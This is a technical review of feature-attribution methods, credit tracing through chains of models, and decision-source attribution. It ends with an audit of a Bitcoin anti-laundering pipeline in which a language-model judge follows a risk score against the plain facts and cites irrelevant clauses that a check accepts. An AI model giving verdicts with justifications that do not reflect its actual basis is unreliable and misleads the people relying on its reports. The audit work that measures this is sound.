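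An applicant who wants to change the outcome needs the interventional version of the score. Chen and colleagues tested this with a logistic regression that predicted defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by each version of the score, then replaced as many as ten of them, in order, with their average values. The predicted odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because the interventional score in a linear formula is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where βᵢ is the input's weight and μᵢ its average, and this is exactly how much the output changes when the input is set to its average. The test still shows how an applicant who followed the observational ranking could waste effort on features that the model barely uses.

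The observational version was better for learning about the world. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the observational ranking found more of the 40 because it assigned importance to relevant genes that the model did not use when it relied on correlated ones instead. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes the choice between the two versions as still controversial and applies both in a fairness audit of US census data.

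Correlated inputs also make scores unstable when a lender retrains its model. In the river example, the model could use the district one month and ethnicity the next, since both fit the data equally well, and all the interventional credit would move from one to the other. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows more generally that when inputs are closely correlated, no ranking from a single model can be faithful to that model, stable across retraining, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of inputs. The paper's remedy is to average the scores over many retrained models and leave inputs within a correlated group unranked. That suits a scientist or a lender choosing a model, but an auditor of one deployed model needs to know what that model does, even if the next version will behave differently.

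### Compared with whom?

An attribution explains how a prediction differs from a baseline, so changing the baseline changes what is explained. Chen and colleagues show this with a neural network trained on US health survey data to predict death within 15 years. When they compared a 74-year-old man with everyone in the data, his age and sex received much of the attribution. When they compared him with other older men instead, sex no longer mattered, age mattered less, and physical activity mattered much more, although the network and its prediction were the same.

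The loss of credit for sex follows from the interventional formula. If everyone in the baseline is male, replacing the man's sex with theirs changes nothing, so the score for sex is exactly zero however the network uses it. This could mislead an auditor, because a lender that explained a woman's rejection by comparing her only with other women would always report that her sex made no difference. An auditor looking for sex discrimination needs a baseline that includes both sexes.

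Chen and colleagues recommend grouping people by traits they cannot change, such as age and sex, and comparing each person with their own group. This suits a patient who wants to know what to do about a high risk, and it produces fewer impossible combinations of inputs. In an audit of discrimination, however, it removes the traits under investigation from the explanation.

Comparing an applicant with a group of people can also give a different attribution score from comparing her with the group's average. Suppose a rule gives one point to applicants who use between 40% and 60% of their available credit, and half the baseline group uses 20% while the other half uses 80%. Nobody in the group gets the point, so an applicant at 50% has an attribution score of 1 compared with them. Compared with their average, which is also 50%, her score is 0. Chen and colleagues therefore calculate a separate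 attribution against each person in the baseline and average the results. In their tests, 1,000 people were enough for consistent scores.

### Following a path from the baseline

Integrated gradients, another widely used method, moves from a reference case b to the actual case x in a straight line and adds up the effect of each input along the way:

φⱼ = (xⱼ − bⱼ) ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xⱼ)(b + α(x − b)) dα

The derivative ∂f/∂xⱼ is the slope of the output with respect to input j, and α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the case. These scores also add up to f(x) − f(b), but they can differ from Shapley values. For example, if f = x₁x₂², with both inputs equal to 1 and a reference of 0, the slopes along the line are α² for x₁ and 2α² for x₂, which gives scores of 1/3 and 2/3. Shapley's rule gives each input 1/2, because the output is 0 when either input is at its reference value. Both sets add up to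 1, and no further fact about f would show that either is the right one.

The method needs the slopes of the model's output with respect to its inputs, which an auditor normally gets from inside a neural network. It does not work for the bank's tree ensemble, whose output is flat except where it jumps. The slopes are therefore zero almost everywhere, and every score would be zero even when the output changed. An input that equals its reference value also scores zero, so a black pixel never gets credit if the reference is an all-black image.

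### What a score cannot reveal

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if an input changed: a positive score is taken to mean that raising the input would raise the output, and a zero score that changing it would do nothing. For example, one study of eligibility rules for cancer trials took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the trial's measure of survival. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites this study and proves that neither inference is safe in general.

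Their theorem has four conditions:

- The method is complete, meaning that the scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline.
- The method is linear, meaning that if a model is a sum of separate functions of one input each, every input gets the score its own function would get alone. The model itself does not have to be linear.
- The input can vary continuously around the case, and some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood that the auditor is asking about.
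- The class of possible models is moderately rich. For any behaviour inside the neighbourhood, it includes models that behave that way there and consist of straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Interventional SHAP is complete and linear, and so is integrated gradients if the model is smooth enough. Suppose an auditor wants to distinguish two behaviours near a case, such as an output that rises with an input and one that falls. The auditor may use any test based only on the scores. Sensitivity is the test's guaranteed rate of detecting one behaviour, and specificity is its guaranteed rate of correctly recognising the other, where "guaranteed" means the lowest rate over all models in the class. The theorem states that

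specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 50% on both, and no test based on the scores can guarantee a better combination.

The proof relies on the fact that a score depends partly on the model's outputs far from the case being explained. Suppose an applicant uses 50% of her available credit, while half the baseline applicants use 20% and the other half use 80%. Two models have the outputs below, and each model's output changes linearly between those points.

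| Share of credit used | 20% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of model A | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Output of model B | 70 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 30 |

With one input, completeness fixes the score at the applicant's output minus the baseline average. This is 50 − 50 = 0 for both models, although using more credit helps her in model A and hurts her in model B. Changing model A's output at 80% from 70 to 50 raises her score to +10, as does changing model B's output there from 30 to 10. Neither change affects anyone who uses between 40% and 60%. Adjusting a model far from the applicant can therefore give her any score without changing the model's behaviour near her. Linearity extends the argument to many inputs, because a model can be a sum of functions like these.

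Bilodeau and colleagues prove that models with the same score can differ in exactly the behaviour the auditor wants to know about. This is more specific than the fact that any summary of a model loses information, so some pairs of different models will always share a score. The theorem does not show that the scores divide the output incorrectly. It also does not cover observational Shapley values, for which they expect a similar result but would need a different proof. Tree ensembles do not meet the fourth condition as stated, because their outputs change in steps.

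### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that an auditor should define the task and then query the model many times near the case. For example, the task might be to find out whether an input can change the output by at least ε when it moves by up to δ. If the output can never change faster than L times the input, then n random queries detect such an effect with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

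and never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, a change of 1% in the output and a change of 5% in the input, the formula gives a detection rate of about 92% after only five queries.

The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs the auditor asks about at once. For ten inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a detection rate above 90% takes about 20,000 queries, and they prove that no other way of choosing queries can do much better in the worst case. The guarantee also requires a finite L. A hard limit such as the bank's override makes the output jump, so no finite L exists, and a narrow exception could fall between the queries. An auditor of a mixed system would have to look for such limits separately, preferably by reading the rules.

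### Replies to the critics

Lenders do not choose their models to defeat auditors' tests, so a worst-case theorem might reveal little about the models they use. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked beyond the worst case. They showed that for a simple family of curves, axⁿ − x with a drawn at random, the sign of the score disagrees with the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time under suitable baselines. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard data sets, including one on credit approval, and measured how the outputs changed when individual inputs moved by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost all the experiments, both at predicting which direction would raise the output and at finding inputs that mattered. Plain slopes and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not reliably.

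These tests favour methods that examine the model near the case being explained, whereas SHAP explains a difference from a baseline that may be far away. This is a fair defence of SHAP, but it doesn't justify using SHAP to answer questions about small changes to a case, as people often do. For example, a loan applicant might ask whether paying off some of her debt would help.

Chen and colleagues argue that each version of Shapley values is meaningful for its own purpose, in response to an earlier criticism that having two versions makes Shapley values unsuitable for explaining models. In their work on pipelines, they prefer the interventional version for debugging because it identifies the inputs that a model's formula uses. An input that the model does not use always has an exact interventional score of zero, so a non-zero exact score for ethnicity proves that the system uses the field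 somewhere, though perhaps only for impossible applicants. The impossibility theorem does not rule out this inference. Estimated scores need more care because sampling error can also produce a small non-zero value.

A zero score in one case does not show that the model never uses that input. Analysts often average the size of an input's scores over a whole data set and discard the input if the average is small. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that this method can discard an input that clearly affects the output. In their counterexample, the real combinations of two inputs lie on a ring. The output depends on both inputs, yet one of them has a score of zero everywhere on the ring. SHAP also uses the model's outputs for combinations off the ring, which never occur in real data, and the researchers chose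 those outputs to make the score zero.

To remedy this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues shuffle each column of the data separately before calculating the scores. The shuffled data include the impossible combinations, so the scores also reflect how the model uses an input there. They prove that if an input's score is zero at every point of this larger space, the output does not depend on that input anywhere in the space. They also prove that if an input's average score over shuffled data is small, removing it would have little effect on the predictions. This holds even for the approximate scores from KernelSHAP, the most popular software method. These results are compatible with the impossibility theorem, which concerns the scores for a single case. They give an auditor a sound way to show that a system hardly uses a protected field, although the system may still use stand-ins for it.

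Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, are more pessimistic about explanations of single cases. They start with all the models that give the observed output for a case, then keep only those that also give the same explanation. An explanation is informative if the remaining set is less complex than the starting set, as measured by how well its members can fit random labels. By this standard, SHAP is informative about shallow decision trees but not about decision trees in general. Plain slopes, which did better in some of Bilodeau and colleagues' tests, are also not informative about smooth functions in general, because the slope at one point does not show how far that slope continues.

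The choice of method also remains open. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) cite an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical order. They argue that asking which explanation is correct is usually ill-posed because each method rests on different assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting those assumptions. Agreement between methods may not be strong evidence that their scores are correct either. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) argues that methods satisfying the usual mathematical conditions tend to give similar scores, so two of them could agree because they share a design. When the task is defined, an auditor can avoid much of this difficulty by checking each method's predictions against what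 the system does when an input changes.

Günther and colleagues suggest that single-case explanations could be useful if the developer supplied more information with them. The developer could disclose that the model is simple, or certify that an explanation holds throughout a region around the case. They doubt that current methods could satisfy Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, without such information. The bank could try to provide it for its own model, but not for the fraud and credit scores it buys. Even its own model may not be simple, because it adds together hundreds of shallow trees.

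## How can credit be traced to inputs through a chain of different models?

If the bank in the loan pipeline runs SHAP on its own model, SHAP attributes the prediction to that model's inputs, including the fraud and credit scores the bank purchased. Chen and colleagues found in their simulation that both scores were extremely important to the prediction, but this is of little use to an applicant who cannot see what went into them. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) also questions whether the last model's explanation is sufficient, and notes that few or no standards exist for explanations that cross from one organisation to another.

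### Treating the chain as one system

An auditor who can run all three models in sequence can treat the chain as a single function of the 22 recorded features and apply any attribution method that needs only query access. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) does this with a model and the data preparation that comes before it. Many models need a category, such as type of employment, split into yes-or-no columns. If SHAP varies those columns separately, it can create an applicant with two types of employment. When the auditor treats the preparation and model as one function, SHAP varies the original field and assigns the credit to it.

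*MbExplainer*, a 2025 method, also explains a whole pipeline by querying it. It covers systems in which a neural network condenses a graph, such as a record of who paid whom, into numbers that a later model combines with ordinary data fields. It identifies the part of the graph, the features of the graph's nodes and the ordinary fields that are most important.

Credit is easier to trace through a chain whose last step is linear. *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience* (2026) explains electricity demand forecasts that are a weighted combination of two neural networks' forecasts. Because Shapley values are linear, an input's Shapley value for the combined forecast is the same weighted combination of its Shapley values for the two networks.

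The loan pipeline allows neither approach. The bank's trees combine their inputs nonlinearly, and no firm can run all three models.

### Passing credit backwards

With Chen and colleagues' method, G-DeepSHAP (Generalized DeepSHAP), each firm needs to run only its own model. The method extends DeepLIFT, which passes credit backwards through the layers of a neural network. An early version of G-DeepSHAP appeared in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019). For one applicant and one person from the baseline, it works as follows.

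1. Divide the difference between the two people's final outputs among the last model's inputs, including any scores from earlier models.
2. Take the credit for one of those scores and divide it by the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline person's. The result is the credit per point of score.
3. Inside the model that produced the score, work out how many points of the difference each input contributed, and multiply by the credit per point.
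4. Do the same for any models further back.

The auditor repeats this for every person in the baseline and averages the results. In symbols, let h₁ to hₖ be the models in order, and let fᵢ be the output after the first i of them. Then

ψᵏ = φ(hₖ)

ψⁱ = φ(hᵢ) · [ψⁱ⁺¹ / (fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(b))]

where x is the applicant, b is the baseline person, φ(hᵢ) holds the attributions inside model i alone, and ψⁱ is the credit for that model's inputs. If a score is the same for both people, the method replaces the division by zero with 0. Chen and colleagues calculate φ exactly for trees and linear models and use DeepLIFT for neural networks. A written rule such as "decline if the fraud score is over 80" is a tree with one question, so the chain can include it.

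The inputs' attributions always add up to the difference in the final output. Step 2 divides by the difference in a score, and the inputs' contributions in step 3 add up to that same difference, so all the credit for the score passes to the inputs behind it.

### Where the split goes wrong

Suppose an upstream model computes s = 2a + b and the downstream output is max(0, s − 2). An applicant has a = b = 1, and the baseline person has 0 for both. The applicant's s is 3 and her output is 1, while both are 0 for the baseline person. G-DeepSHAP first credits s with the full output difference of 1, or 1/3 per point of s. Since a contributed two points and b contributed one, it then gives 2/3 to a and 1/3 to b.

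The exact Shapley values are 1/2 each. Alone, a raises s only to 2 and b raises it only to 1, so the output stays at 0 in both cases, and whichever input is added second gets all the credit. G-DeepSHAP produces a different answer because it gives equal credit to every point of s, although the first two points don't change the output without the third.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method is biased and say they accept this in exchange for speed. Checking that the scores add up will not reveal the bias, since both pairs of numbers add up to 1. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes DASP, a less biased alternative for neural networks, but it requires at least as many runs of the model as there are inputs and supports fewer kinds of layer.

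The error can be much larger at a hard limit. Suppose the bank declines anyone with a fraud score over 80. An applicant scores 81 and a baseline person scores 80. Compared with the baseline, one of the applicant's inputs adds 20 points and another subtracts 19. The decision changes from 0 (approve) to 1 (decline) over a one-point difference, so G-DeepSHAP assigns a credit of 1 per point and gives the two inputs +20 and −19. The exact values are 1 and 0, because the first input pushes the score over the limit with or without the second. Averaging over 100 baseline people reduces the error, but this one comparison still adds 0.2 to the first input's average credit for a decision that can only be 0 or 1.

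The method's answer also depends on how a company has divided the calculation. If a and b can only be 0 or 1, the rule "output 1 if both are 1" always gives the same result as the two-step formula. When that rule is written as a single tree, G-DeepSHAP assigns 1/2 to each input. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot guarantee implementation invariance, the property that models with identical outputs receive identical attributions. A lender could therefore change its stated reasons by reorganising its software, even if every decision stayed the same.

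Chen and colleagues prove that G-DeepSHAP is exact when every model in the chain is linear, but the proof does not cover scores that tie with the baseline. For example, if the first model computes s = a − b and the second outputs s unchanged, an applicant with a = b = 1 has the same score as a baseline person with a = b = 0. G-DeepSHAP then gives both inputs 0 credit, although the exact values are +1 for a and −1 for b.

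### What surfaced in the loan pipeline

The three simulated firms used different models and different shares of the 22 features.

| Firm | Model | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud scorer | 100 small trees | 3 features about when the applicant opened accounts |
| Credit scorer | Neural network with two internal layers of 100 units | 9 features, mostly about payment history |
| Bank | 100 small trees | The other 10 features and both scores |

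Chen and colleagues trained the "fraud" model without any data on fraud. Like the other two models, it was trained to predict whether the applicant would repay the account within two years. A real fraud score would have a different target, and the bank's model might use it differently.

G-DeepSHAP was used to explain the bank's model's predictions for 1,000 applicants, with 100 people as the baseline. It passed the credit back to the inputs of the fraud and credit models. The age of the applicant's oldest account stood out in the fraud model, and the number of months since the last missed payment stood out in the credit model. Explaining the bank's model alone had shown neither of these inputs.

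The second effect is odd because a low number of months since a missed payment pushed the prediction towards good risk, although a recent missed payment is normally a bad sign. An auditor would want to check how the data set records people who have never missed a payment, because a special low value for them would produce this pattern. An auditor who saw only the explanation of the bank's model would have had no reason to check this.

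### An image network feeding a tree model

Chen and colleagues also tested the method on a chain whose intermediate values have no names. They trained a neural network to recognise handwritten digits, then removed its final layer so that it output 100 numbers for each image. A boosted tree ensemble used those numbers to decide whether the digit was a zero, and was right 99.8% of the time. An explanation of the trees alone would have listed some of the 100 numbers, which mean nothing to a person.

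When G-DeepSHAP passed the credit back to the pixels, the important ones were in the stroke of the zero and the empty space in its middle. The empty space could get credit because the baseline was 100 random digit images, many of which have ink there. LIME's attributions also showed the shape of the digit, but they consistently gave credit to the area around it as well.

A chain can also end in a measure of the model's error, which lets an auditor trace the error, instead of the prediction, back to the inputs. Chen and colleagues tested this with a tree ensemble trained on US health surveys from 1999 to 2008 to predict death. They deliberately changed body weights in the 2011 to 2014 records from kilograms to pounds, then attributed the model's error to its inputs. Weight stood out as a cause of large errors among people who had died. It did not stand out among survivors, because the model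 associated higher weight with a lower risk of death and the inflated figures made its correct predictions more confident. An auditor needs records of actual outcomes to use this method.

### What an ablation test measures

Most of the evidence that G-DeepSHAP's scores are useful comes from ablation tests, which replace the highest-scoring inputs with averages or other reference values, as in the LendingClub experiment. If the scores are good, the model's output should fall quickly. A second test first replaces the inputs with the most negative scores, which should make the output rise.

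For the image chain, Chen and colleagues replaced the top 10% of pixels in sets of five images and repeated the test 20 times. G-DeepSHAP did better than KernelSHAP and LIME, and about as well as IME, which, like KernelSHAP, estimates Shapley values from queries. It was about ten times faster than the query methods, each of which used 100,000 samples. For the loan pipeline, they replaced the five highest-scoring features. G-DeepSHAP was competitive with KernelSHAP and IME and several orders of magnitude faster. It performed much better than LIME and was about ten times faster.

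These results show that G-DeepSHAP ranks influential inputs near the top, but not that the sizes of its scores are right, because an ablation test uses only their order. In the example with a and b, removing either input reduces the output from 1 to 0, so the biased scores of 2/3 and 1/3 pass the test as well as the exact ones. Testing only the top five features also leaves the other 17 largely unchecked, and one of those could be a protected trait with a small but illegal effect. Like interventional SHAP, the test can create impossible applicants, because it replaces inputs with averages.

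### Passing credit between firms

Separate firms can follow the same steps without sharing their models. The bank explains its own model, then tells the firms that sold it the fraud score and the credit score how much credit each score received. Each firm divides that credit among its own inputs and returns the result, and the bank combines the results into one explanation for the applicant. Chen and colleagues knew of no other method that worked for models held by different institutions. Query methods fail here because they require someone to run every model.

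The firms have to cooperate and use the same baseline. Step 2 divides by the difference between an applicant's score and one baseline person's score, so an average credit per applicant is not enough. For 1,000 applicants and 100 baseline people, the bank would send each firm 100,000 numbers, and both firms would need records on the same 100 people. The simulation met this condition easily because all the features came from one data set.

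The bank could check that the returned scores add up to the credit it sent, but not how the firm divided that credit among its inputs. A firm that wanted to hide its use of postcodes could move the credit for postcodes to account age without changing the total. An outside auditor would need access to the firm's model to detect this. The returned scores also reveal some information about that model. If the credit formula were linear, a bank that knew how far an applicant and a baseline person differed on one input could calculate that input's weight from a single returned score.

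Inputs at different firms can also affect each other. In the simulated pipeline, opening a new account would change the number of recent accounts, which the fraud model uses, and probably the average age of the applicant's accounts, which the credit model uses. G-DeepSHAP treats these inputs as unrelated. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, instead assign credit to the causal links between features, so a feature can get credit for its effect through another one. Their method needs a correct diagram of these causal links, which are usually unknown even to whoever built the chain and knows how its models connect.

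### Longer chains

Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, studied what happens when each firm passes on a slope-based explanation like those LIME produces. If the credit score rises by 2 points for each extra year of account age, and the bank's output rises by 0.1 for each point of credit score, the combined slope is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 per year. Errors multiply too, so if five firms in a row each overstated a slope by 10%, the combined slope would be about 61% too high.

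Their theorem concerns a chain of d models in which each explanation has an independent random error. The upper limit on the expected squared error of the combined explanation grows exponentially with d, and they show that this limit is tight. They also ran simulations with small neural networks and 12 input features. As they added more levels of models, or more models per level, the direction of the combined explanation differed more from that of an explanation made with access to the whole system. A person who followed the combined explanation would also have had to change more to get a different outcome.

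Hopkins and colleagues used 50 or 100 queries for each simulated explanation, but they say that fitting one can take hundreds or thousands, so a careful firm's errors might be smaller. They did not test G-DeepSHAP, which has no sampling error in its attributions for tree models, but its credit per point can be badly wrong at a threshold. They advise regulators that a law requiring explanations should either limit the size of the chain or demand more accuracy from upstream firms as the chain grows, and this advice applies to any method of this kind.

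### When someone can run the whole chain

Chen and colleagues recommend G-DeepSHAP for debugging and for finding patterns worth investigating. For high-stakes decisions, they think an interpretable model or a method with full guarantees, run to completion, may be better, though they consider neither feasible for chains of proprietary credit scores. Lending is a high-stakes use, so this reservation applies to the method's most obvious application. For lenders that have not yet built a system, *XStacking* (2025) proposes making stacked models, in which one model learns from the predictions of others, explainable from the start.

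A regulator who could run all three models would have better options. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, examine these options for banks' credit-loss forecasts, which also come from long chains of models. Exact Shapley values for the loan pipeline would take about 4.2 million runs of the whole system for a single baseline person, one for each subset of features. The Owen value needs fewer runs because it puts the inputs into groups and considers only the orders in which one group finishes before the next begins. With the three firms' features as the groups, it would take at most 6,160 runs by Mei and Lin's formula.

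The Owen value shares credit differently from the Shapley value and usually gives different scores, so Mei and Lin say analysts should choose the groups before they see any results. In the example with a and b, however, both rules give 1/2 each. Both rules also require every mixture of old and new inputs to run and make sense, which can fail when, for example, a new version of a model expects a different data format. The loan pipeline's models are small enough that a regulator could also do the full 4.2 million runs for a few pairs of applicants and baseline people, and compare the exact values with the scores the firms had passed to each other.

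## Which component made the decision?

Anyone who can run a whole chain can switch off one part and see whether the decision changes. In the loan example, the bank's auditor takes a declined applicant, replaces the fraud rule's output with "does not apply", and reruns the final step with everything else unchanged. If the bank would now approve her, the rule decided her case. The auditor doesn't need to run the fraud firm's model, because the test changes only what the bank does with the score.

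The replacement has to be a value the next component can accept, and it should represent what the system would do without the missing part. For a rule, the natural choice is to assume it never applies. A purchased credit score is harder to replace, because a zero would describe a terrible applicant. The average score is closer to neutral, but it turns the test into a comparison with an average customer, much like the choice of baseline in feature attribution.

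In *Who Makes the Decision?*, Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed this kind of test into a method called decision-source attribution. They choose each component's neutral value in advance and report it with the results. The method measures a component's responsibility for a single decision, its credit over many runs, and how much of an upstream score's effect passes through it.

### When two components would each have been enough

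Suppose a bank screens payments for money laundering. A language model, the judge, reads the evidence on each payment and decides whether to flag it. A fixed rule, the override, flags every payment linked to a high-risk account. When both flag the same payment, an auditor can switch off either one and the payment will still be flagged by the other. Testing one component at a time would therefore suggest that neither contributed to the flag.

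The measure of responsibility solves this by letting the auditor change other components as well. If k is the smallest number of other components that must change before the component under test makes a difference, that component's responsibility is 1/(1 + k). The judge's flag matters only once the override is off, so k is 1 and the judge's responsibility is 1/2. The override's responsibility is also 1/2, for the same reason. A component that decides alone has a responsibility of 1. In a unanimous vote of 11 people, each voter's responsibility is 1/6, because five others would have to switch sides before one vote could decide the result.

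The definition, from Halpern and Pearl's theory of causation, has a further condition. With the component's actual output in place, the payment must still be flagged even if the auditor makes only some of the other changes. This matters when one component cancels another's output. Suppose the bank adds a gate that cancels the judge's flag if the regulations the judge cites do not support it. On this payment the gate does so, but the override flags the payment anyway. The override now has a responsibility of 1 and the judge has 0.

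### Credit over many runs

A language model may give a different verdict when the auditor runs it again, so one recorded run may be unrepresentative. The second measure is the Shapley value, which divides the credit for a flag among the components. It is calculated from the value of each group of components, which is the probability of a flag when only that group runs and the other components are set to their neutral outputs. Suppose there is no gate, the judge flags a payment in 80% of runs, and the override always flags it. The judge then gets 0.4 of the credit and the override gets 0.6.

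Credit can also be negative. In the example with the gate, suppose the judge always flags the payment and the gate always cancels that flag. The three components can join in six orders. The judge adds a flag only when it joins first, which happens in two orders. The gate removes a flag only when it joins after the judge and before the override, which happens in one order. The override adds a flag in every order except judge, override, gate.

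These results assume that a missing gate lets every flag through. If a missing gate instead keeps every flag from reaching the judge, the credit changes, even though the system and the payment are the same.

| Component | Credit if a missing gate passes flags | Credit if a missing gate blocks flags |
|---|---|---|
| Override | 5/6 | 1 |
| Judge | 1/3 | 0 |
| Gate | −1/6 | 0 |

If a missing gate is treated as passing flags, the judge gets a third of the credit for a payment that its flag did not affect. Chaughule and colleagues found a similar conflict when they tried an override that could also clear flags. The override received negative Shapley credit but no responsibility in cases where the gate had already rejected every flag. They consider both answers correct, because responsibility describes what happened in one run and the Shapley value describes what a component contributes across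 configurations. A customer who asks why the bank stopped her payment needs the answer based on responsibility.

### Following a score through the judge

An upstream risk score can affect a decision along several paths. A rule may read it directly, and the judge may also see it and adjust its verdict. To separate the paths, the auditor gives the rules one score and the judge another. Let Y(r, j) be the outcome when the rules read score r and the judge reads score j. For a change from a low score l to a high score h:

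direct effect = E[Y(h, l)] − E[Y(l, l)]

indirect effect = E[Y(l, h)] − E[Y(l, l)]

total effect = E[Y(h, h)] − E[Y(l, l)]

An auditor who can rerun a pipeline can create mixed cases, in which different components receive different values of the same variable. Researchers in medicine or economics can't observe a person with two values of the same variable at once, so they need assumptions to estimate effects that depend on such cases.

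The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total. In the pipeline that Chaughule and colleagues audited, a report to the authorities requires a transaction score of at least 0.70 and also depends on which regulations the judge cites. Raising only the score given to the rules from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the reporting rate by 32 percentage points. Raising only the score given to the judge had no effect, because the rules still received 0.1, below the threshold. Raising both increased the rate by about 41 points, about 9 more than the sum of the separate effects.

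### A rule that flags and a judge that explains

The audited system monitors Bitcoin transactions for money laundering. It combines most of the kinds of component in a mixed decision system.

1. One graph model scores each transaction for risk, and another scores the wallets (Bitcoin accounts) linked to it.
2. A language-model investigator looks up information about the transaction and its neighbours.
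3. A retrieval component finds relevant clauses in six regulatory documents.
4. The judge, a small open language model called Llama 3.1 8B, reads the evidence, the clauses and the transaction score, then gives a verdict with citations.
5. A gate downgrades the judge's flag if the cited clauses do not support it.
6. The override flags the transaction if any linked wallet scores at least 0.90, whatever the judge's verdict.

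Chaughule and colleagues measured credit for flags on 120 cases from Elliptic++, a public data set. In 40 cases, the transaction was linked to a wallet labelled illicit, and the other 80 were legitimate transactions.

| Cases | Override | Judge | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 120 | +0.554 | +0.119 | −0.087 |
| 80 legitimate | +0.444 | +0.179 | −0.130 |
| 40 linked to illicit wallets | +0.775 | 0 | 0 |

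The pipeline's average probability of flagging a case was 0.587, and the override accounted for about 94% of that. The judge and the gate together accounted for the remaining 0.03. The judge flagged only legitimate transactions, and the gate cancelled most of those flags. An analyst would still read the judge's written reasons, which cited regulations, as the explanation for a flag that came from a threshold on wallet scores.

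The zeros in the last row follow from arithmetic, since the override must get all the credit for flags in any group of cases that the judge never flags. The researchers report such results separately as consequences of the design. They had reason to be careful, because in their initial runs the server had silently cut off prompts that were too long. When they repeated the test with a short limit, the judge gave no verdict in 70% of cases, and its credit was indistinguishable from zero. An auditor who missed the truncation would have mistaken a configuration error for a fact about how the system divides its work.

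A component can receive high credit for a decision and still be wrong. Of the 40 transactions linked to illicit wallets, 8 were illicit themselves, and the override fired on 4 of those. In a separate test on later transactions, the pipeline flagged 12 of 26 illicit ones and 18 of 48 legitimate ones, and every flag came from the override. Attribution identified the rule that the bank would need to fix, but showing that the rule was poor required labelled cases.

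### Changing the score and nothing else

Even if the judge's verdicts rarely changed the final decision, they might still have depended on the evidence. To find out, Chaughule and colleagues switched off the gate and the override and gave the judge 76 sets of evidence, once with a risk score of 0.10 and once with 0.90. The sets were 24 invented cases under a made-up policy, 28 written cases covering 14 laundering schemes, and 24 real Bitcoin transactions. Each laundering scheme had a violating and a compliant version that differed only in the decisive facts.

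The experiment tested four language models as the judge, using two prompts. The pipeline's prompt told the judge to match its verdict to a risk tier based on the score, while a neutral prompt described the score as an uncertain estimate. The table shows how many percentage points higher each model's flag rate was when the same evidence came with a score of 0.90 rather than 0.10.

| Model | Written schemes, pipeline prompt | Written schemes, neutral prompt | Bitcoin, pipeline prompt | Bitcoin, neutral prompt |
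|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 48 | 100 | 57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15 | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86 | 9 | 100 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 42 | 10 | 100 | 0 |

With the pipeline's prompt, the score decided every model's verdict on every Bitcoin transaction. The zero for Qwen2.5 14B is not an improvement, because that model never flagged a Bitcoin transaction with the neutral prompt. The features in this data set have no names, so a model can learn little from reading them, and deferring to a fairly accurate detector is reasonable. The written cases are a stronger test because their facts are plain. When the score contradicted those facts, the deployed model still followed the score in 96% of calls, compared with 16% for Llama 3.1 70B. Some of this effect comes from the prompt, since the neutral wording halved it for the deployed model.

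The citations were no more reliable. The researchers replaced the clauses in each written case with clauses about a different scheme and hid the score. The deployed model still flagged 90% of the violating cases and often quoted an irrelevant clause word for word. The pipeline's citation check accepted all of these quotations because it tests only whether the quoted text exists.

In the full pipeline, the judge's dependence on the score hardly affected the final flags. With the deployed model, the judge flagged nothing at scores of 0.1 or 0.3 and everything at 0.7 or 0.9. But the gate rejected nearly all of these flags, and the probability of a final flag changed by less than 4 percentage points. Testing the judge alone would have exaggerated the judge's influence on the final flags.

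Hiding the score from the judge did not make its verdicts independent of it either. The investigator had seen the scores while gathering evidence, and this left traces in the evidence, such as how many wallets it had looked up. A simple classifier could use these traces to rank a high-scoring legitimate case above a low-scoring one 80% of the time. The credit figures cover only what happened after the investigation, because the researchers gathered the evidence once for each case and then held it fixed. The figures therefore give the investigator no credit for influencing the judge. In 17 of 154 investigations, a tool had also returned information derived from the correct label.

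### The same test on two published systems

Chaughule and colleagues also tried a few interventions on two systems that other researchers had published. One of them, OCR-APT, looks for attacks in records of computer activity. A graph model selects suspicious parts of the record, and a language model writes a report on each. They gave the language model all 26 candidates, 18 of them harmless, including some the graph model had not flagged. The language model described every one as an attack, and still did so after they removed the alarming wording from the prompt and asked for a plain verdict. So only the graph model's selection separated attacks from harmless activity.

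RiskTagger uses a language model to grade how suspicious an Ethereum address looks. In the published code, every grade becomes the same label, 1, and an answer of "no suspicion" drops the address without a label. The auditors tested 40 addresses, half of them linked to a large theft. Rerunning identical inputs changed the grade for 21 of the 40, as did adding false high-risk tags. The final label changed for at most one address in each group of 20. Reading the code would have revealed how grades map to labels, but the test also showed how unstable the grades were.

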